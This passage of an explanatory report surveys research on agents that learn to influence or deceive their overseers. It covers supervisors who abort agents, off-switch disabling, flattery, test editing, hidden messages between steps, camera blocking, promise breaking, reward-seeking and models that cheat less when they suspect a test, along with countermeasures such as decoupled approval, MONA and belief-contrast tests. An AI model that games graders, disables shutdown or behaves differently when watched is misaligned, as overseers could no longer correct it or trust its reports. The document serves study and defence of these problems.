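| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, and the supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 |

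An agent that always chose reality and never exploited the flaw would average 1.8. The evolution strategy does better by behaving well in the simulation, so that the supervisor lets it exploit the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low rewards, because the supervisor can see that something is wrong with the reward function.

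All four algorithms had the same environment and supervisor, so a causal diagram of the environment could not have predicted which agents would deceive the supervisor. Whether an algorithm is on-policy (learns about the policy it is following) or off-policy doesn't predict it either, because Virtual Sarsa is on-policy but behaves like Q-learning, which is off-policy.

Ignoring interventions also has a drawback. In a second environment, a supervisor may stop the agent unless it first disables its off switch. In a third, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves are random. Agents trained with Q-learning or Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while those trained with Empirical Sarsa or the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. An algorithm that can't account for being overruled can't account for damage to itself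 either, unless the designers represent that damage as part of the environment.

These results come from very small environments, and the convergence proofs assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Langlois and Everitt didn't test the policy-gradient methods that developers commonly use to train language models. A team therefore can't conclude that Q-learning would make a large agent safe, but it still needs to know how its own algorithm responds to an overseer's interventions.

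### Selection outside the training loop

A process that selects among trained agents may respond to an incentive even if the learning algorithm ignores it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as if it were absent, and revealed if the learner would act on it given enough capacity and training.

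Their simplest test for agents is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the agent's reward by half a point now and raises it by one point at the next step. An agent that cares only about its immediate reward should therefore defect every time, even though constant cooperation would earn 0 per step instead of −0.5. With ordinary training, the agents learned to defect every time.

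Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of learners from the best 20% and makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. Each learner was still trained to maximize only its immediate reward, but those that happened to cooperate ranked higher when the learners were compared, so the method copied them. In large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate even though the reward had not changed.

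The same thing could happen to an agent with an overseer. Suppose a company trains its agent on one report at a time, but then keeps whichever version has the highest ratings after three months. A version that flatters managers early on would get higher ratings later because of their goodwill, so the company would keep it.

Context swapping can hide the incentive again by rotating the learners through parallel copies of the environment, so the benefit of cooperating goes to whichever learner arrives next. In the prisoner's dilemma, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training in most cases, but cooperation still reached 20% with only 10 learners and a comparison after every step. For the company, context swapping would mean assigning each version to a different manager every week.

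Swapping did not work well in Krueger and colleagues' simulated recommendation service. Changing the score used for selection, as in the experiment with path-specific objectives, worked better. Population-based training made the recommenders more accurate, but users' interests also changed faster and further. This extra drift appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, so a team that tested only weaker ones would have concluded that population-based training was harmless.

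An outer loop isn't always necessary. Q-learning trained only on immediate reward kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. Because the agent usually repeats its last move, it mostly cooperates just after cooperating, which earns 0, and defects just after defecting, which earns −0.5. Cooperating therefore looks at least as good as defecting, although defecting would earn more after either move. If flattery has a lasting effect on an overseer, an agent that flatters could make the same mistake and attribute the effect of its earlier flattery to its latest.

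Both kinds of failure matter for designs that depend on an agent being short-sighted. Besides setting the discount rate to zero, the team has to examine how it chooses between training runs, saved versions and settings. It can also run the prisoner's dilemma test on the complete training process before using that process with a real overseer.

### Approval for an action the agent did not take

Some designs avoid relying on the agent to predict an uninfluenced overseer by changing the training signal. One is decoupled approval, which Uesato and colleagues proposed in 2020. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, and the overseer rates how much they approve of the other. Training then makes the rated action more or less likely, depending on the rating.

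Under decoupled approval, an action that tampers with the feedback changes the rating of some other action, so the agent gets no credit for the tampering action. Uesato and colleagues prove that this gives the agent the right incentives for a natural class of distortions, both during training and at convergence. They also tested the method in a simulated 3D world where the agent could change the feedback by moving the objects that carried it. Agents trained in the standard way learned to tamper, while agents trained with decoupled approval learned the intended task.

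The design needs no model of the overseer, but it makes two causal assumptions. One is that tampering doesn't favour particular actions. Suppose the agent in the running example flatters, and so charms the overseer, 70% of the time. If charm added 7 points to every piece of work, solid work would score 10.9 on average and flattering work 7.9, and training would correctly favour solid work. But in the example charm adds 7 points to flattering work and only 2 to solid work. Solid work then averages 7.4 and flattering work still averages 7.9, so training favours flattery. This is how the bad fixed point described earlier arises.

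The other assumption is that judging an action doesn't expose the overseer to its influence. This is reasonable when the influence comes from carrying out the action, such as moving a sensor. It fails for written work, because the overseer has to read a flattering report to judge it, and reading it charms them. They would give it 10 whether or not the agent had officially submitted it. Decoupled approval therefore works better when an agent might interfere with the overseer's instruments than when it might persuade the overseer.

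### Short horizons with far-sighted approval

MONA, short for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval", comes from a 2025 paper by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action if high rewards follow later, whatever the reason. MONA strengthens an action only for its immediate reward and for the approval of an overseer who judges its likely long-run usefulness. The agent can still learn good plans, but only if the overseer can see in advance that they are good.

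The paper tested three kinds of reward hacking that take more than one step:

- A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, with a reward if the program passed. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were easy to pass.
- A language model handled loan applications in two steps, where it could learn to hide information in its first message for use in its second.
- An agent in a gridworld was supposed to push one box into a hole. Under ordinary training, it learned to block the camera that monitored the hole and then push in more.

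MONA prevented the multi-step strategy in each setting. In the programming task, for example, the reward for the program did not count towards the earlier step of writing the test, so the model gained nothing by making the test easy.

In the running example, suppose a friendly but thin report would earn 5 and solid work would earn 6. The friendly report would also charm the overseer, who would then give each later piece of solid work 8 instead of 6. Ordinary training favours the thin report if at least one piece of solid work follows it, since 5 + 8 is more than 6 + 6. Under MONA, only the immediate scores of 5 and 6 count, so training favours solid work.

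MONA doesn't help with the original flattering report, which charms the overseer and earns 10 points in the same step. Manipulation was worth 7 + 2n points when the charm lasted for n further pieces of work. MONA removes the 2n and leaves the 7, so manipulation no longer gains value as the agent works longer, but the agent still flatters. The paper states that MONA doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step.

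The causal assumption is that the overseer's approval does not depend on what happens after the action. If the overseer approves plans only after seeing that they succeeded, the approval reintroduces the later rewards, including any that the agent gained by influencing someone. Longer steps also weaken the protection, because the agent can exert more influence within one step.

MONA moves the need for foresight from the agent to the overseer. This avoids many of the problems with learned world models, which is useful because the theorem on myopic agents implies that good behaviour would not be evidence of a good model. However, the agent can't learn a useful strategy that its overseer doesn't recognise. As agents become more capable, this limitation will probably matter more, and the temptation to let outcomes influence approval again will probably grow.

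### Objectives that agree in training

The problems so far arise when training rewards something the designers didn't intend. An agent can also learn the wrong objective when every reward is correct. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent remains competent in new situations but pursues something that matched the intended goal only during training.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case in which an agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right of the level instead. It also mentions a pneumonia detector that learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray.

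An incentive-removal design leaves the same ambiguity. Suppose it works perfectly in training, so that solid work always earns 6 and flattering work always earns 3. An agent could then earn full marks with any of at least three trained objectives: doing work that is useful to the overseer, doing solid work out of habit, or doing whatever earns the highest score. An agent with the last objective, called a reward-seeker, does solid work only because it believes the scores come from a sober overseer. If it later concludes that customers' ratings decide which version of it survives, it has an incentive to charm them.

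Even after designers remove the score's incentive to influence the overseer, the trained agent may still care about its score. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that reward-seeking is one of a family of motives that fit training equally well, and that it's far from certain any of them will arise.

In the coin example, the usual remedy is to vary the training, for example by moving the coin, so that running to the right stops working. This does not expose a reward-seeker, because it scores well wherever the designers put the coin.

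### Giving a model contrasting beliefs about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to separate these objectives by changing what a model believes. They measured how much its behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader, the automated process that scores its answers.

They trained each model further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, written as though some claim were true. In one set, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. A second set reversed these preferences. The documents described only what each party wanted and never how an AI system behaved, so the model had no examples of AI behavior to copy from them.

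Changing only the belief about the grader had not worked. A model that learned that the grader liked a certain style often inferred that users liked it too, so adopting the style could have been an attempt to serve either. Giving the two parties opposite preferences forces the model to choose. Let p be how often the model uses a certain style when it believes that the grader wants it and the other party doesn't, and let q be how often it uses that style when the preferences are reversed. The measure is the difference between the logarithms of the odds:

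$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

A positive number means that the model sides with the grader.

To check the method, researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming problems, the measure correctly identified which party each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, it showed the version trained to please users still slightly favouring the grader, perhaps because the original model already did and the additional training was too weak to reverse this.

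They then applied the method to four successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved during a single run of reinforcement learning that included no safety training. The styles were trivial, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. The models' choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, which suggests that the models hadn't simply become more responsive to documents in general.

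Another experiment involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, even though breaking the promise would let it finish the task.

| What the documents said | Early version broke its promise | Late version broke its promise |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task; OpenAI's leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty; OpenAI's leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

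The late version broke its promise more often in the first case, whereas a model that followed its developers would have done so more often in the second. The difference was 4.2 on the log-odds scale for the late version and 0.7 for the early version. Results were similar on a task that tempted the models to falsify reports.

Training that rewards cheating appears to strengthen a model's tendency to shift towards the grader's preferred style. Redwood Research had trained two models on programming tasks until they learned to edit the tests. The average shift was 86 percentage points in the trained version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original model. In the trained version of Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2 in the original.

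This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model give more weight to its grader, but it comes from one training run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks, and the increase was small or uncertain on some of them. A null result would also be hard to interpret, because Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably, and the models did not always recall the new beliefs when they were relevant.

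### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Reward-seeking can spread through training without anybody rewarding it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the average level of a trait, z, changes under selection by

$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w},$$

where w is reward. In an invented example, a model writes ten answers. Five are good and earn 1, and five are bad and earn 0. The model thought about the grader while writing four of the good answers and one of the bad ones. The covariance is 0.15 and the average reward is 0.5, so thinking about the grader becomes 30 percentage points more common, rising from 50% to 80%. The paper's own toy model showed the same pattern. A trait that played no part in the reward rose when it was correlated with the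 quality of an action, and fell when the correlation was negative.

The post *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when training should favour reward-seeking, in which an agent reasons about reward, over behaviour that earns high reward without such reasoning. It hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare.

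A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a model can do well on each type of task either through a habit that works only for that type or through reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader wants and works for every type. Each habit starts out 1,000 times as common as reward-seeking, and each round of training triples every strategy that scores well in it. After ten rounds on one type of task, the habit for that type is still 1,000 times as common. If the ten rounds cover ten different types, each habit triples once while reward-seeking triples ten times, which makes reward-seeking about 20 times as common as any one habit.

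But the calculation would be the same for any other general strategy, such as trying to do what the user wants. If every grader rewards exactly that, variety doesn't favour the reward-seeker over the helpful agent. If one grader in ten rewards something else, the helpful agent misses one tripling and ends up at a three-to-one disadvantage.

This is another reason to remove the incentive to influence the overseer, since each grader that rewards an agent for influencing it gives the reward-seeker an advantage. Removing the incentive in one environment isn't enough, because an agent that learned to study its graders in a thousand programming tasks may use the same strategy when it writes reports for a manager.

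### Testing the agent's stake in its judgment

A team can adapt the contrasting-beliefs experiment to test an agent trained under an incentive-removal design. The team makes two copies of the agent and trains each further on one of two matched sets of documents. One copy learns that its grader rewards flattering work and users want plain work, while the other learns the reverse. Both copies then do the same tasks.

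| What the trained agent pursues | Grader rewards flattery, users want plain work | Grader rewards plain work, users want flattery |
|---|---|---|
| What users want | Plain | Flattering |
| A high score | Flattering | Plain |
| Plain work, out of habit | Plain | Plain |
| Flattery, out of habit | Flattering | Flattering |

Only an agent that pursues a high score follows the grader in both cases. The team should look at how often each copy flatters as well as the difference between them, because an agent that flatters out of habit shows no difference. Højmark and colleagues used about 300 samples per condition in their honesty experiment, enough that a difference of more than about 8 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance.

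The team should run the test on several versions saved during training, since a rising trend is easier to interpret than a single figure. Any flaw in the documents that favours one party affects every version, so it can't easily explain a change between versions.

A test that takes less work is to change whether a grader is visible. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment by Qi and colleagues at Anthropic, who trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. The resulting model cheated on many graded tasks, but it would help with a terrorist plot or escape onto the internet only when a prompt said that it would be graded and the grader was clearly visible. Otherwise it refused, just as the ordinary model did. A team that tested the model only in ordinary conversation would have missed this behavior.

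Low rates of cheating can't replace such tests. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a cheating rate of 0.8% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had a rate of 4.1%. These figures are encouraging, but a model could also get a low rate because it predicts that cheating would be caught.

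### Models that suspect a test

An agent that cares about its score also has a reason to care whether it is being tested. OpenAI found that reasoning about these things increased during the capabilities training of o3 and newer models.

Reasoning about a possible test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses how Anthropic looked for such an effect in models' internal states. Awareness of a test appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema notes that Anthropic didn't report whether this made the models behave better or worse, or by how much.

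peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured the effect on one task that tempts models to cheat. Adding a line to the prompt that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced cheating by Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice describes the work as very tentative, and it involved a single task. Still, if the effect is general, a test that looks like a test could miss most of the behaviour it is meant to find.

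This is why Højmark and colleagues changed the models' beliefs through training instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt. When they stated it in the prompt, some models recognised the conflict as a trap. One chose the users' preference because it expected graders to reward that choice, so it passed a test for reward-seeking even though it was seeking reward.

An agent is less likely to recognise beliefs instilled through training as part of a test, but the tasks themselves may still make it suspect one. If its behaviour follows the grader despite any such suspicion, it probably has a stake in how it is judged. Behaviour that doesn't follow the grader is weaker evidence, because the agent may have no such stake or may have guessed what the test was for.

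Teams can reduce the ambiguity by building tasks from real work. Anthropic has begun doing this with scenarios based on its internal transcripts. But according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company accepts that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

Teams can also look inside the model. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that an internal monitor detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. Suppression is another way to change only what the agent takes into account about its judge, and it doesn't require the agent to believe a document.

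Neither method is certain to keep working. Højmark and colleagues warn that a more capable model might notice that someone has altered its beliefs and hide the preferences that the test is meant to reveal.
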